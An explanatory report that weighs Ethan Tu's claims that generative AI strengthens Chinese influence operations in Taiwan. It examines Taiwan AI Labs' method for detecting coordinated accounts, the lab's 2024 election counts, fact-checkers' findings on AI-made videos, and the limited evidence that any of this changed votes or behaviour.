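# Ethan Tu on generative AI and Chinese influence operations in Taiwan

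## Who Ethan Tu is and what he says generative AI changes

Ethan Tu (杜奕瑾) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who founded PTT, Taiwan's largest online bulletin board, and Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation in Taipei. He warns that generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) makes Chinese influence operations against Taiwan easier to run and harder to recognise. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people in another society believe or do, and the people running it often hide that they are the source.

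China claims Taiwan as its territory, though the government in Beijing has never ruled the island, which elects its own president and legislature. Taiwan's parties disagree about how to handle that claim. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has held the presidency since 2016, treats Taiwan as already sovereign and keeps its distance from Beijing. The Kuomintang (KMT) favours more contact with China. The smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) presents itself as an alternative to both. On 13 January 2024 the DPP's Lai Ching-te won the presidency with about 40% of the vote, against 33% for the KMT's Hou Yu-ih and 26% for the TPP's Ko Wen-je, but the DPP lost its legislative majority the same day.

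### Tu's career and the lab's funding

Tu started PTT as a student in 1995. He later spent 11 years at Microsoft, where he ran AI research and development in more than 44 languages, according to La Razón's *Taiwán fabrica el 100 % de los chips avanzados* (2026), a Peruvian newspaper report on his meeting with Spanish-speaking journalists. His teams worked on the voice assistant Cortana and on Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, picked up their racism, and went offline after about a day. He recalled in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *ChatGPT使用者破億!「生成式AI」是什麼* (2023), a radio interview transcript, that nobody had worked out who would be legally responsible for what Tay said.

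Tu left Microsoft in 2017 to set up Taiwan AI Labs. He has given two explanations, which may well both be true. He told The Washington Times (2024) that he left because of Microsoft's business with China. In an account in his own words on the Taiwanese news site Anue, he emphasized instead that he expected AI to transform industry as the internet had, and that he wanted to do the research in Taiwan as a nonprofit.

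Descriptions of the lab's funding conflict. The Washington Times calls it privately funded, while Taiwan's Central News Agency, in Focus Taiwan's *'Troll groups' use missile alert debacle to influence election* (2024), called it "government-backed". Taiwan Today's *Plans for Taiwan AI Labs unveiled* (2017) supports the first description, naming local enterprises and investors, including the chip designer MediaTek, as the source of the money. However, a former science and technology minister is one of the lab's directors, according to La Razón. The Foreign Ministry also gave the AI foundation that Tu chairs, rather than the lab, NT$80,499 (roughly US$2,600) towards one person's trip to a cybersecurity conference in Tel Aviv in December 2025, according to the grant report *一一四年度補助案成果報告書* by the foundation, 台灣人工智慧發展基金會. The evidence therefore suggests that the lab was privately funded at its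 founding and that a related organisation has since received some state support, but the total of any public money is unknown.

Tu also has a stake in whether people accept his account of the threat. His lab built Infodemic, a public platform for tracking coordinated accounts (social media accounts that act together while posing as unconnected people), and he recommends such tools as a defence. He has probably looked at more suspect accounts than most of his critics, but his claims about the threat still need support from people who don't build these tools.

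### What Tu says has changed

Tu has made his case in interviews spread over nearly four years. In the radio interview, whose transcript dates from March 2023, he began with chatbots rather than propaganda. The host had joined his lab the previous September, so the questioning was friendly. Tu said ChatGPT writes long, polite answers and can cite authorities for false claims. Its developers have trained it to avoid replies that cross legal or moral lines. Tu thinks this training improves most answers but makes the remaining errors harder to notice, because they are just as polite. A chatbot's false statements may therefore persuade more people and do more harm.

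This is plausible, but it concerns accidental errors, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, rather than organized campaigns. Tu made a more important claim later in the same interview, when he said that AI can express one idea "a hundred ways". At the time, analysts often looked for manipulation by using word clouds and term frequency to find words that recur across thousands of posts. This works when five hundred accounts paste the same slogan, but it can fail when software rewrites the slogan for each account. "A vote for this party is a vote for war" and "elect them and your son goes to the front" carry the same narrative, a storyline repeated across many posts in different words, but share almost no vocabulary. To connect such posts, an analyst needs software that groups them by meaning.

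Tu saw the same problem in fraud, where each scam message can now differ from the last, and in malicious code that rewrites itself as it spreads. He also acknowledged that detection has limits, because once someone builds a tool that recognises AI-made material, an attacker can train a generator against that tool until its output passes.

Tu described the same technique in video during a panel at Columbia University on 28 March 2024. He said fake accounts had moved from text to short clips that used different voices and backgrounds but pushed the same narratives, the Taipei Times reported. Detection software must therefore turn speech into text before it can compare one story with another.

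He added targeting to his argument in the National Endowment for Democracy's *Forum Q&A* (2024), where he said that AI tools let hostile actors reach different groups with narratives tailored to each. This is the least documented part of his argument. The published interview gives examples of false stories, such as a claim that Japan dumps nuclear wastewater off Taiwan's coast, but no example of one story adapted for two audiences.

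Most recently, in *How AI is Shaping Taiwan's Security, Society, and Strategy*, a Taiwan Frontlines podcast episode online by April 2026, Tu recalled that fake accounts used to be easy to recognise because they had no profile or picture. Since generative AI arrived, they have had profiles and timelines, and some can reply to users who write to them. He said ordinary users find them increasingly hard to spot, but software that follows an account's activity can still detect them. He may be right that his own method still works, but one would expect the maker of the software to say so.

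In early December 2026, Tu told journalists at a meeting covered by La Razón that cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to change how a population thinks, was the biggest problem Taiwan faced. He also criticized chatbots, for a different reason than in 2023. He said a model's answers depend on who trained it and on the language of the question, so a question in English gets the American view and one in Chinese gets the Chinese view. By his account, a Chinese model will not answer a question about Tiananmen, confirms that China is a peaceful country, and describes Taiwan as an island that constantly challenges stability. Users get these slanted answers by asking the chatbot themselves, without any fake accounts involved.

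### Whether cheaper propaganda means more influence

Most of this seems to depend on falling costs, but Tu does not say in any of these interviews that AI makes propaganda cheaper. He comes closest in the 2023 radio interview, where he says AI can produce a great deal of content with little effort, but he was explaining why some magazines and journals had begun to refuse AI-written submissions. His argument implies lower costs, because if one idea needs a hundred versions, someone has to write them, and software does that for almost nothing.

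Others make the claim outright. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said in 2023, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with National Review*, that only well-resourced, state-backed actors could once mount such attacks, but that anyone could now do so "at virtually no cost". Tang's evidence came from telephone fraud with cloned voices. Asked about elections, Tang said the season was still some way off. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Manufacturing Deceit* applies the claim to spreading manipulative material as well as making it. Tom Wilson, a public governance practitioner in Taipei, argued in the Taipei Times in June 2026 that AI also changes when campaigns run, because those that needed human labour peaked around elections, whereas automated agents could in theory run all year.

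"Virtually no cost" is too broad a claim, because a campaign pays for several things: making the content, running the accounts that post it, getting the posts in front of people, and holding their attention against everything else on their screens.

AI has made content easy to produce. In *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, the Taiwan FactCheck Center reports that it tried publicly available software and found that a user could make a good-quality AI film in under thirty minutes. AI can also write a profile, fill a timeline and answer messages, but an operator still needs accounts that the platform does not remove, and buying an established page with real followers costs money. Distribution can cost money too. Pei-Chi Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, describes a network of Chinese origin that spent $15,000 on advertisements aimed at Taiwan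 and that people seemed to be running by hand. If anything, AI makes attention scarcer, because every other publisher and advertiser has the same tools.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a campaign costs 100 units, of which 60 go on production and 40 on everything else. If production becomes 90% cheaper, its cost falls from 60 to 6, and the whole campaign costs 46. The saving is the share multiplied by the reduction:

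0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, or 54% of the original total.

The operator has saved 54 units, more than half the budget, but reach may not have changed, because the same number of posts goes out through the same accounts with the same advertising. If the operator spends the savings on more content, they buy nine further batches at the new price. The campaign then puts out ten times as much material, but its audience has no more time than before. If the savings go to accounts and advertising, that budget rises from 40 to 94 and reach probably grows, though probably less than proportionally. The size of the saving also depends on production's starting share of the cost. If that share had been only 20%, the same technical advance would have saved 18%.

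So cheaper production does not automatically lead to greater influence. Tu's statements suggest two ways generative AI could increase influence, neither of which depends on price. An account that has a history and replies to other users may last longer before a platform or a suspicious reader catches it. And a message written for a particular group may influence each person who sees it slightly more than a generic one would. Researchers could measure both effects.

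Tu has not done so in these interviews. On the Taiwan Frontlines podcast, Jason Hsu, a former legislator, asked him for one or two concrete cases in which AI-enabled bots or synthetic media had measurably shifted public behaviour. Tu cited a rumour from early in the Covid-19 pandemic that Taiwan was running out of toilet paper. That was more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so it is not evidence about generative AI. He then described videos about Gaza, many of them in Mandarin, that told one story with different actors and backgrounds. These illustrate the technique well, but he gave no figure for their effect. The Washington Times reports another case from his lab, in which false content about egg imports led to panic buying in 2023. However, Taiwan had a real egg shortage that year, which can cause panic buying on its own.

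The election result does not settle the matter either. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025) concludes that the AI-made disinformation added to political polarisation but failed to sway the outcome. Lai did win, but nobody knows what his share of the vote would have been without the campaign against him, and the campaign could have changed some votes without changing the winner. The result shows only that a large supply of cheaply produced material did not bring victory to the side Beijing preferred.

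### What practitioners told Florian Schneider

The best check on Tu's account from outside his lab is a set of interviews from the spring of 2025. Florian Schneider, who teaches at Leiden University, conducted them for *Fake Factory*, a study for Taiwan's National Central Library. He spoke for one to two hours each with 16 fact-checkers, literacy trainers, civic technologists, policymakers and analysts who work on disinformation in Taiwan and whose sympathies span the party spectrum. He anonymised all of them, so readers cannot rule out that one or two have worked with Tu.

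Several of them described the same changes as Tu. One said that a hundred videos used to take a huge team many months to edit, and that "just one guy" could now make them quickly. A fact-checker complained that the centre could debunk one or two fake videos while 99 more stayed up on YouTube. Another gave the clearest support for Tu's point about rewording, saying that before AI the same text appeared everywhere with a few words changed. Now the wording and even the meaning shift from post to post, and some versions go to pet lovers and others to food lovers. Tu's own 2024 interview has no such example of targeting.

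Others in the same study doubted that generative AI had changed much. An analyst said that Chinese operations did not yet use it in a mature way and were fairly easy to detect. A colleague pointed out that the people who do this work studied languages and often lack technical skills. A third analyst granted that the technology existed but doubted that anyone needed it, since "the low tech is still useful". A fact-checker said that the response to AI-made images and videos was much the same as to crude fakes.

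These two groups disagree less than it seems, because the people who marvel at the lone video-maker are talking about what the tools allow, while the sceptics are mostly talking about what Chinese operators were doing with them in early 2025. Operators can learn to use more of what the tools allow, and the tools have improved a great deal since those conversations, so the remarks about immature use are now the most dated. The sceptics' practical point, that an operator gains little from a better forgery if a copied post or a misleading caption already works, has probably dated less. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which also drew on interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, found that the word "deepfakes" has an outsized influence on what such people expect and therefore on which countermeasures they put first. That criticism applies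 less to Tu than to many others, because his argument rests on repetition and disguise and hardly needs a convincing fake of a real person.

Schneider's interviewees also shared Tu's worry about slanted chatbots. One analyst estimated that about 98.6% of the Mandarin text used to train large language models comes from the mainland and 1.4% from Taiwan. Schneider cites only the analyst for this figure. A policymaker said that, in their experience, ChatGPT gives mainland ideas of democracy when asked about democracy in Chinese.

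When Schneider asked what made Taiwan vulnerable in the first place, though, at least 13 of the 16 named polarisation, and AI was not the main answer. One analyst explained that fake accounts seldom invent a story. In most cases, the KMT criticises something the DPP has done, and accounts that the analyst believes have links to China amplify the criticism. In these cases Taiwanese politicians have already written the material, so production is a small part of the operation's cost and cheaper content saves the operator very little. The operator would benefit much more from more believable accounts, the change Tu described in 2026.

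## How Taiwan AI Labs identifies coordinated accounts, and what it counted

Tu's lab looks for accounts that join the same discussions at roughly the same times, rather than for signs that any one account is fake. A fake account with a history and plausible replies can look like any other user, but someone who runs a hundred of them still has to coordinate their activity.

### Why Tu judges behaviour and not truth

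Tu chose this approach before ChatGPT existed. In a 2022 podcast interview, he called it very dangerous to let AI decide whether news is true, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *#俄烏資訊戰 AI輔助辨識假訊息 PTT創世神杜奕瑾*. He also distrusted the companies already making these decisions. Facebook had rejected one of his appeals immediately, and he doubted that anyone had reviewed it properly. In 2021, his lab released a browser extension that collected posts Facebook had removed, and the lab judged that 98% of them were neither disinformation nor hate speech. People who install such a tool probably already suspect that Facebook removes posts unfairly, so the figure may not hold for Facebook as a whole.

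His other reason comes from PTT's founding principle that every user's voice should count equally. On National Education Radio in August 2022, he said that people are free to take sponsorship openly to praise Russia and disparage Ukraine, but he objected to those who hide the arrangement and make a paid message look like public opinion. An analyst quoted in *Fabricating the Facts* (Schneider 2026), a later version of Schneider's interview study, made the related point that a network of fake accounts can push true content. Fact-checking would not catch a network that posts only true content.

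Jao notes that Meta and OpenAI have also reported good results from looking at behaviour rather than content. The drawback is that many people act together for innocent reasons. Fans of a politician post the same comments under the same posts every day, and software that doesn't check whether claims are true needs another way to tell these fans from a paid campaign.

### From comments to troll groups

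The lab publishes its results on Infodemic. Its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) and its staff's interviews show roughly how the system works:

1. The lab collects news articles and comments from Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and PTT.
2. It groups the articles and comments about one happening into an "event", such as a party's announcement of its candidate, and counts the comments.
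3. It looks for accounts that join the same discussions and stay out of the same discussions, or that post the same comment again and again.
4. It puts those accounts into numbered clusters, which it calls troll groups. "Facebook #61009" is one.
5. It sorts each group's comments into narratives, and a language model called Taiwan LLM summarises the findings.
6. It compares the narratives with those of five outlets whose editorial line the Chinese government directly influences: the People's Daily, Haiwainet, Xinhua, the Global Times and China Central Television.

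The third step matters most, and Tu explained it on the radio in 2022. The lab used the phi coefficient, a standard measure of how often two yes-or-no events go together. For two accounts, let *a* be the number of threads in which both comment, *b* and *c* the numbers in which only one of them does, and *d* the number in which neither does. Then:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Suppose there are 1,000 threads and each account comments in 100 of them. By chance they would meet in about 10, which gives a phi of 0. If they meet in 12, phi is 0.02, the value Tu gave for ordinary users. If they meet in 42, phi is 0.36, close to the 0.35 that he gave for the two largest groups on PTT. (The thread counts are invented, but Tu's two values are not.)

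Tu said that chance would produce such a value 1.9 times in a million, which he called less likely than being struck by lightning. It is slightly more likely by the odds he gave for lightning, which were between one in 700,000 and one in a million. The number of comparisons is a bigger problem, because ten thousand active accounts form about 50 million pairs, and around 95 of those would reach that value by luck alone. Luck still can't plausibly explain the cluster of nearly a hundred accounts that Tu described. Shared habits might explain part of it, because two people who follow the war in Ukraine and read PTT at lunch will keep turning up in the same threads without any plan.

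As further evidence of coordination, Tu noted that one group worked from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m., Monday to Thursday, and another from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on Wednesdays and Thursdays. Some accounts that posted about Ukraine in 2022 had also appeared in the lab's analysis the year before. He suspected that public relations firms ran the accounts and rotated them to avoid detection. He added that some groups seemed to be promoting entertainment programmes, so the method also detects ordinary marketing.

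It is harder to judge how the system worked in 2024. Tu said the lab had opened its PTT detection method and list of accounts to others in November 2021. The election report refers readers to Infodemic's FAQ for its method. The report itself does not give the threshold for calling accounts coordinated, explain how the lab scores similarity to Chinese media, estimate how often the software is wrong, or state whether the lab applied the PTT measure to Facebook. Applying it there would be a problem, because PTT shows every user the same page, whereas Facebook chooses what each user sees. If Facebook shows one post to a thousand like-minded people on the same evening, they will appear together because of the ranking, even if they are not coordinating.

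Generative AI creates a different problem for step 3. *TeleTwin* (2026), which tests detectors on a simulated version of the messaging app Telegram, says language models now make it easy to avoid the surface signal of many accounts pushing the same content at the same time. If an operator varies both the wording and the posting times, detection must depend more on which discussions the accounts choose.

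### The week before the election

The lab's report covers 30 December 2023 to 6 January 2024, the last full week before polling week. Its first page lists 1,271 events and 9,357 news items, 606 of them (6.48%) from Chinese state-affiliated media. Of 2,232,393 comments, the lab attributed 41,733 (1.87%) to 3,495 troll accounts. That is about twelve comments per account over the week, fewer than many enthusiastic users write.

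Later in the report, the lab introduced its platform-by-platform analysis with smaller totals: 846 events, 7,645 articles, and 35,895 troll comments out of 1,488,050 (2.41%), from 3,279 accounts. The lab did not explain the difference. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, only 0.78% of the remaining 744,343 comments are troll comments, so the headline percentage depends a good deal on which discussions the lab includes.

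Either way, troll comments were a small share of the total, but they were concentrated on a few pages. Tsai Ing-wen, the outgoing president, received far more of them than any candidate. Two groups, #61009 with 439 accounts and #61019 with 170, wrote most of the troll comments on her page and on Lai's.

| Facebook page | Troll groups' share of all comments | The two groups' share of troll comments | The two groups' share of all comments |
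|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai Ing-wen | 20.92% | 81% | 16.9% |
| Lai Ching-te | 7.04% | 76% | 5.4% |
| Ko Wen-je | 2.85% | 36% | 1.0% |
| Hou Yu-ih | 1.76% | 41% | 0.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. If the lab classified the accounts correctly, about one comment in six on the president's page came from 609 accounts in two groups. A visitor reading the comments there would have got a distorted idea of public opinion, which is the harm Tu objects to.

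Some of the groups look less convincing. TikTok #74034 consists of three accounts, and in September 88.9% of their comments were versions of one cheer for Ko. They were most active around noon on weekdays. This could be a tiny paid operation, or three Ko supporters commenting on their lunch breaks. The comments from Facebook #61019 take conflicting political positions. In the largest narrative (23.3%), the accounts called for voters to bring down the DPP. In the next (9.1%), they accused the KMT of scams, and in another (7.4%), they urged people to choose the right person and cheered on the "Taiwan team", which reads like support for Lai. The lab interprets such a mixture as an attempt to divide society. But the software might also have grouped heavy commenters from rival camps because they argue under the same posts.

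None of these figures measures how many comments AI wrote. The comments the lab quotes are mostly slogans, cheers and rows of emojis, the kind of repetition that Tu says AI makes unnecessary. That fits what the sceptics told Schneider about low-tech methods. But a system that looks for repetition will mostly find accounts that repeat themselves, so the totals could have missed a campaign that reworded everything that week.

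The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Graphika, an American firm that analyses social networks, had found more than 800 Facebook profiles, most of them probably inauthentic, spreading videos from a persona called "Agitate Taiwan". This is outside evidence that organised accounts were active before this election, which supports the lab's general claim but does not verify its list of accounts. A study for the Thomson Foundation, summarised by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, repeats the lab's figures, but this does not verify them either.

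### What a small error rate would do

When only about 2% of comments are coordinated, even an accurate detector can make many false accusations. Take 100,000 comments, of which 2,000 are coordinated, and a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- correct flags: 0.90 × 2,000 = 1,800
- false flags: 0.01 × 98,000 = 980
- total flags: 2,780, of which about 65% are correct

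The detector is right about 99% of innocent people, but more than a third of the comments it flags would still come from them. The estimate of the problem would also be too high, at 2.78% instead of 2%.

Suppose the lab's detector had these invented error rates. Across all comments, where it flags 1.87%, only about 47% of the flags would be correct. On Tsai's page, where it flags 20.92%, about 96% would be. The figure for her page should therefore be much more reliable than the overall one if the detector makes mistakes equally often everywhere, but it may make more of them on her page. People who comment on the president's page every day are the ordinary users most likely to look coordinated. And because the lab classifies accounts rather than single comments, wrongly flagging one person makes all of that person's comments count as troll comments.

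Wang Ming-hung, a computer scientist at National Chung Cheng University, said investigators can accept missing some fake accounts but must never accuse innocent people, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI做事實查核有辦法比人更客觀嗎*. Following his rule would mean raising the threshold and accepting a lower count. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary comments instead of 1%, and still caught 90% of the coordinated ones, about 95% of its flags would be correct. Outsiders can't tell which error rate is closer to Infodemic's without a sample of accounts whose owners have been identified by other means. In *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (October 2024), the Taiwanese research group IORG similarly recommended transparent ways to validate both government and non-government research on foreign manipulation.

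### Whether China runs the accounts

In 2022 Tu told National Education Radio that people who agree with Beijing are not necessarily paid by it, that payment is very hard to prove, and that his lab is not a national security agency. By the election, the lab was making a stronger claim, that troll groups appeared to be taking their cues from Chinese state-affiliated media (Chung, 2023, *'Troll' accounts taking cues from China state-affiliated media*, Central News Agency). Tu said that between September and November those outlets had portrayed the DPP as pushing Taiwan towards war. In December the outlets turned to Taiwan's economy and the possible end of a cross-strait trade agreement, and the troll groups followed.

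This is evidence of a connection, but the news itself could cause the same shift. A real trade dispute would turn both Chinese editors and Taiwanese voters towards the economy. Their concerns also overlap in the lab's breakdown of PTT #60004, a group it presents as increasingly aligned with Chinese media. Between September and December, the war narrative never exceeded 8% of the group's monthly total, while the complaint that the DPP governs badly stayed around 30%. Many Taiwanese voters would have made that complaint without any Chinese influence.

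The links that troll groups shared are better evidence. The lab put the narrative that Taiwan is part of China at 19% for December, and few people in any of Taiwan's main parties campaign on that claim. Three of the ten Facebook groups where troll accounts shared the most links were a forum for Chinese people in Belt and Road countries, a group for Chinese patriots, and a group for learning from Mao Zedong.

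But the group that shared the most links, Facebook #61007, mainly criticised the Chinese Communist Party. It had 575 accounts and shared 242 posts and videos between September and December, 22% of all coordinated sharing. The YouTube channel that troll groups linked to most often was Voice of Hope TV, which has ties to Falun Gong, a religious movement that Beijing bans. Schneider lists Falun Gong's media among the sources of disinformation in Taiwan, separately from the Chinese state. Chung also reported that the most active troll group on YouTube in mid-December either supported the DPP or attacked its opponents. So, by the lab's own findings, the accounts in a troll group are not necessarily Chinese.

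The order of events can also suggest that a story started in Taiwan rather than in Chinese media. On 2 January 2024 KMT legislators said at a press conference that more than a thousand DPP members held shares in Medigen, a Taiwanese vaccine maker. Troll groups on PTT took up the story, and Chinese state-affiliated media echoed it on 3 January, according to the election report. In the report's summary, the lab reverses the order, describing Chinese media concentrating on the vaccine scandal and troll groups following suit. The detailed chronology suggests that Chinese editors borrowed a Taiwanese argument that was already spreading. It doesn't rule out Chinese control of the PTT accounts, but it gives no reason to assume it.

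Taiwanese organisations also have reasons to run such accounts. *Detecting Inactive Cyberwarriors from Online Forums* (2023) notes that politicians, parties and public relations firms have all spread disinformation on PTT. In 2022 city councillors called for an investigation into Taipei city government employees accused of organised posting on PTT while Ko was mayor (Hioe, 2022). Posting during office hours doesn't distinguish these cases from Chinese ones, because Taipei and Beijing share a time zone.

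Other researchers have used evidence that the lab's report lacks. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, attributed some of the false stories in this election to Spamouflage, a network it had followed for years. According to 李's *澳洲智庫ASPI報告揭露 台灣2024總統大選期間的中國假訊息網絡*, US Justice Department documents suggest that the network may have links to Chinese law enforcement, the foreign ministry or a Communist Party department. Precise timing can also be evidence. An analyst told Schneider that when Chinese state media publish a story first and influencers repeat it within two minutes, "that's not going to be natural". Users' IP addresses can help show where a campaign comes from, but the platforms that hold them have become less open with researchers. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Stronger Together* says attribution became much harder after Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle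 in August 2024.

### The satellite alert

On 9 January 2024, four days before the vote, Taiwan's defence ministry sent phones across the country an alert about a Chinese satellite launch. The English text wrongly called the satellite a missile, and the ministry later apologised. The next day Tu told a forum that posts from accounts that showed signs of coordination had flooded social media, especially Facebook. He said these accounts mainly criticised the government's cross-strait policy, the Taipei Times reported. The lab said it had found a systematic attempt to accuse the government of using the alert to influence the election.

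In the election report, however, the lab wrote that fake accounts had spread information about the alert "to promote the government and the ruling party". The alert came three days after the report's counting period ended, so the weekly totals can't show which description is right. Both could be right if different groups took opposite sides, but a translation error is at least as likely. The English report translates Medigen's Chinese name literally, as "high-end", and a sentence about accounts accusing the government of promoting the ruling party could easily have lost the accusation. The lab could settle the question by publishing the comments.

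## AI-made videos and fake personas, from the 2024 election to 2026

Taiwan AI Labs counted comments, and people could have written nearly all of the ones it quotes without AI. The AI-made material in the 2024 campaign was mostly video and audio. The Taiwan FactCheck Center examined this material more closely than the lab did, checking files one at a time and sending some to forensic experts.

### Altered recordings of politicians

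In November 2023, while the KMT and the TPP were arguing over a joint presidential ticket, an obscure YouTube account posted a clip of Lai, their DPP opponent. In it, he appeared to say that the two parties represented mainstream opinion and that Hou and Ko would make a good team in either order. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing* (2023), Wei-Ping Li traced the pictures to real footage from 16 November. Lai had said the opposite on both points, but someone had cut out the negatives.

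The lips didn't match the sound, and the voice was slightly too low. Experts told the centre that AI tools could have made or altered the voice. The Thomson Foundation study, *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election* (Hung, Fu and colleagues, 2024), says "other dubbing methods" are also possible. AI use is therefore possible but unproven, and the deception depended on cuts that any video editor could make.

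The evidence of AI is stronger for a 58-second recording that newsrooms had received by email that August. In it, a voice like Ko's claimed that Lai's team had paid people to welcome him in the United States. Fact-checkers asked experts but had trouble establishing whether it was fake, according to Hung and colleagues. Nine days after the email, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said the recording was very probably a deepfake, made with machine learning so that a real person appeared to say something he hadn't.

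A TikTok video of Xi Jinping advising Taiwanese voters had visible signs of editing, including a thin line across his forehead. It seems to have started as a joke, because one of the first accounts to post it regularly mocked him. Other users then added captions saying that Xi supported KMT and TPP candidates. In a case like this, finding the person who made the video wouldn't identify the people who used it to deceive.

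In late December, someone dubbed a video of Rob Wittman, an American congressman, to make him appear to endorse Lai. The footage came from a 2022 television interview about Ukraine. The Taiwan FactCheck Center thinks the clip began on a private TikTok account before reaching Reddit, Facebook and PTT. The voice didn't match Wittman's, but few people in Taiwan know what he sounds like. It isn't clear whom the clip was meant to help, since a DPP supporter might want an American endorsement and Beijing might want an example of American meddling.

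### The virtual presenters

In the last weeks of the campaign, some videos replaced real politicians with virtual presenters, computer-generated people who read a script. In one, a female presenter said Lai had fathered children with mistresses, repeating unsubstantiated rumours that were about ten years old. The Taiwan FactCheck Center judged that AI had generated the video, citing her lip movements, her facial features and the blurred objects behind her.

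The centre found 101 accounts that posted, shared or commented on it. Of these, 98 had published their first posts between September and December 2022, more than a year before the vote, and the accounts had published almost nothing else. Their profile pictures came from other users or celebrities, and their comments were identical. They were very different from the lifelike accounts Tu described in 2026, and a suspicious reader who clicked on a profile would have had a good chance of recognising it as fake.

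"The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a document full of baseless rumours about the outgoing president, surfaced in late 2023. Shortly before the election, virtual presenters read it aloud in a series of videos, which spread on X, Facebook and a website mainly for literary works. According to the Investigation Bureau, AI-made videos in this period first appeared on YouTube, Facebook and other platforms. Facebook pages, including some run from countries such as Cambodia and Myanmar, then promoted them, and the videos reached Taiwanese groups that normally discuss entertainment, religion or neighbourhood affairs.

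There is good evidence in this case of both AI use and a Chinese connection. Jao notes that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute identified AI-generated news anchors in the campaign and attributed it to Spamouflage, and Google documented the same activity.

Other scandals from that week are harder to classify. Hung and colleagues list the rumour that Lai had an illegitimate child among the AI-made fakes, citing it as an example of short videos and audio that added generated sound to scripts from content farms. But they trace the rumour to a post on X with a supposed DNA report attached. It reached the mainstream media, and the situation worsened after a KMT legislative candidate and a former legislator repeated it in public. They also list a leaked sex video that rumour-mongers linked to another candidate, Lo Chih-cheng, but say outsiders found it hard to tell whether it was real. They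 give no evidence that the video involved AI, so a count of AI disinformation that includes it may be too high.

### What Taiwan AI Labs added

The lab wrote in its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* that it had detected "a significant number of potentially AI-generated scandalous videos", which troll groups helped to spread. It gave no count of the videos or their views. Its example was the Secret History, and it credited the discovery to Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who exposed the accounts on the morning of 9 January.

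The lab then checked when the YouTube accounts were opened. Most dated from 5 to 8 January and had uploaded only videos related to the Secret History. This is useful evidence of coordination, because unconnected people rarely open accounts in the same four days to post the same thing, but it doesn't show that the videos were made with AI. The lab called them AI-generated in a heading and "suspected to be AI-generated" in the text below it, and described no test that would establish whether they were. It also didn't link the accounts to any of its numbered troll groups in that passage. The fact-checkers and the Australian institute are therefore better sources on the AI presenters.

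### Whether the 2024 videos had an effect

Doublethink Lab, a Taipei organisation that studies Chinese influence, presented its findings six days after the vote. It expected generative AI to make content cheaper, more sophisticated and more plentiful. But its analysts acknowledged that they struggled to distinguish manipulation from real public opinion, and they did not reach a conclusion about the effect on Taiwanese society, Taiwan News (2024) reported.

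According to that presentation, internet celebrities' influence had increased by "about 18% to 40%" in two years, which could mean a rise from 18% to 40% or a rise of between 18% and 40%, and more than half of Taiwanese had faith in their democratic system. None of the presentation's figures measure how many people saw an AI-made video or what they did afterwards.

Wendiggensen (2025) used open-source AI tools to analyse video footage, articles and social media posts together. He concluded in a conference talk, *The Real AI Race*, that AI-generated content had minimal impact because few people engaged with it. The talk's summary describes "vast amounts" of material but gives no sample size or engagement rate.

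He also said that China had run no significant AI disinformation campaign, which seems to contradict the Australian findings on the Secret History. The disagreement is probably over what counts as "significant". An analysis that Jao quotes found that the Secret History campaign had "limited reach, with practically no engagement from organic users".

Low engagement is a good reason to doubt that the videos had a large effect, but it isn't quite proof, since some people watch without commenting and others receive a file in a private chat. Wendiggensen required less evidence for his alternative explanation, that the real influence came from Taiwanese billionaires with financial ties to China who had invested in or created local media outlets. These outlets reached millions of viewers, but that doesn't show they changed votes either.

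Hung and colleagues say that false information doesn't influence political decisions in the short term but does influence debate about national identity in the long term. They collected and sorted news stories, government documents and other groups' reports. This method can show what circulated but can't test either claim.

### Toilet paper and eggs

Tu's examples of changed behaviour involve shopping. On the Taiwan Frontlines podcast, he said that the false story about toilet paper running out appeared first in Taiwan, then in Japan, Australia and the United States, and he took the repetition as a sign of a single strategy. But the pandemic was spreading across the same countries at the time, and shoppers in one could see pictures of empty shelves in another. A shortage rumour also needs little outside help to cause panic buying, because people who expect their neighbours to hoard have a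 reason to buy early, even if they know the factories have plenty.

The egg case at least comes from the right period. Hung and colleagues list two waves of false stories in 2023, one about the egg shortage in March and April and another about imported eggs and American pork in September and October. Fear of a shortage gives people a reason to stock up, but alarming stories about imported eggs may lead them to buy fewer of those eggs. Anyone who claims that disinformation caused panic buying needs to say which stories came before which purchases.

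Shops' daily sales figures would help answer this. A researcher could compare sales before and after a story spread, and between places where many people saw it and places where few did, while allowing for how many eggs were on the shelves. Tu cited no such figures on the podcast. Even a clear effect wouldn't show that AI played a role, because the toilet-paper rumour predates today's tools and the accounts of the egg stories don't establish that AI produced them.

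### AI-made content since 2024

The most direct evidence of AI-written text is a line from an AI prompt left in a post by a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces low-quality articles. The prompt asked for a historically accurate article of at most 500 words for a Taiwanese audience, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but Wang's research team found it in the post's editing history, according to Jao. This happened no later than February 2026. The line shows that AI was used and that the article was meant for Taiwanese readers, but it comes from a single post and doesn't show who commissioned it.

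OpenAI has documented AI use on a larger scale against targets other than Taiwan. Its February and June 2026 reports describe covert campaigns linked to China that used ChatGPT to write content and plan strategy. The targets were the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and policy debates in the United States. These campaigns make similar work on Taiwan more likely.

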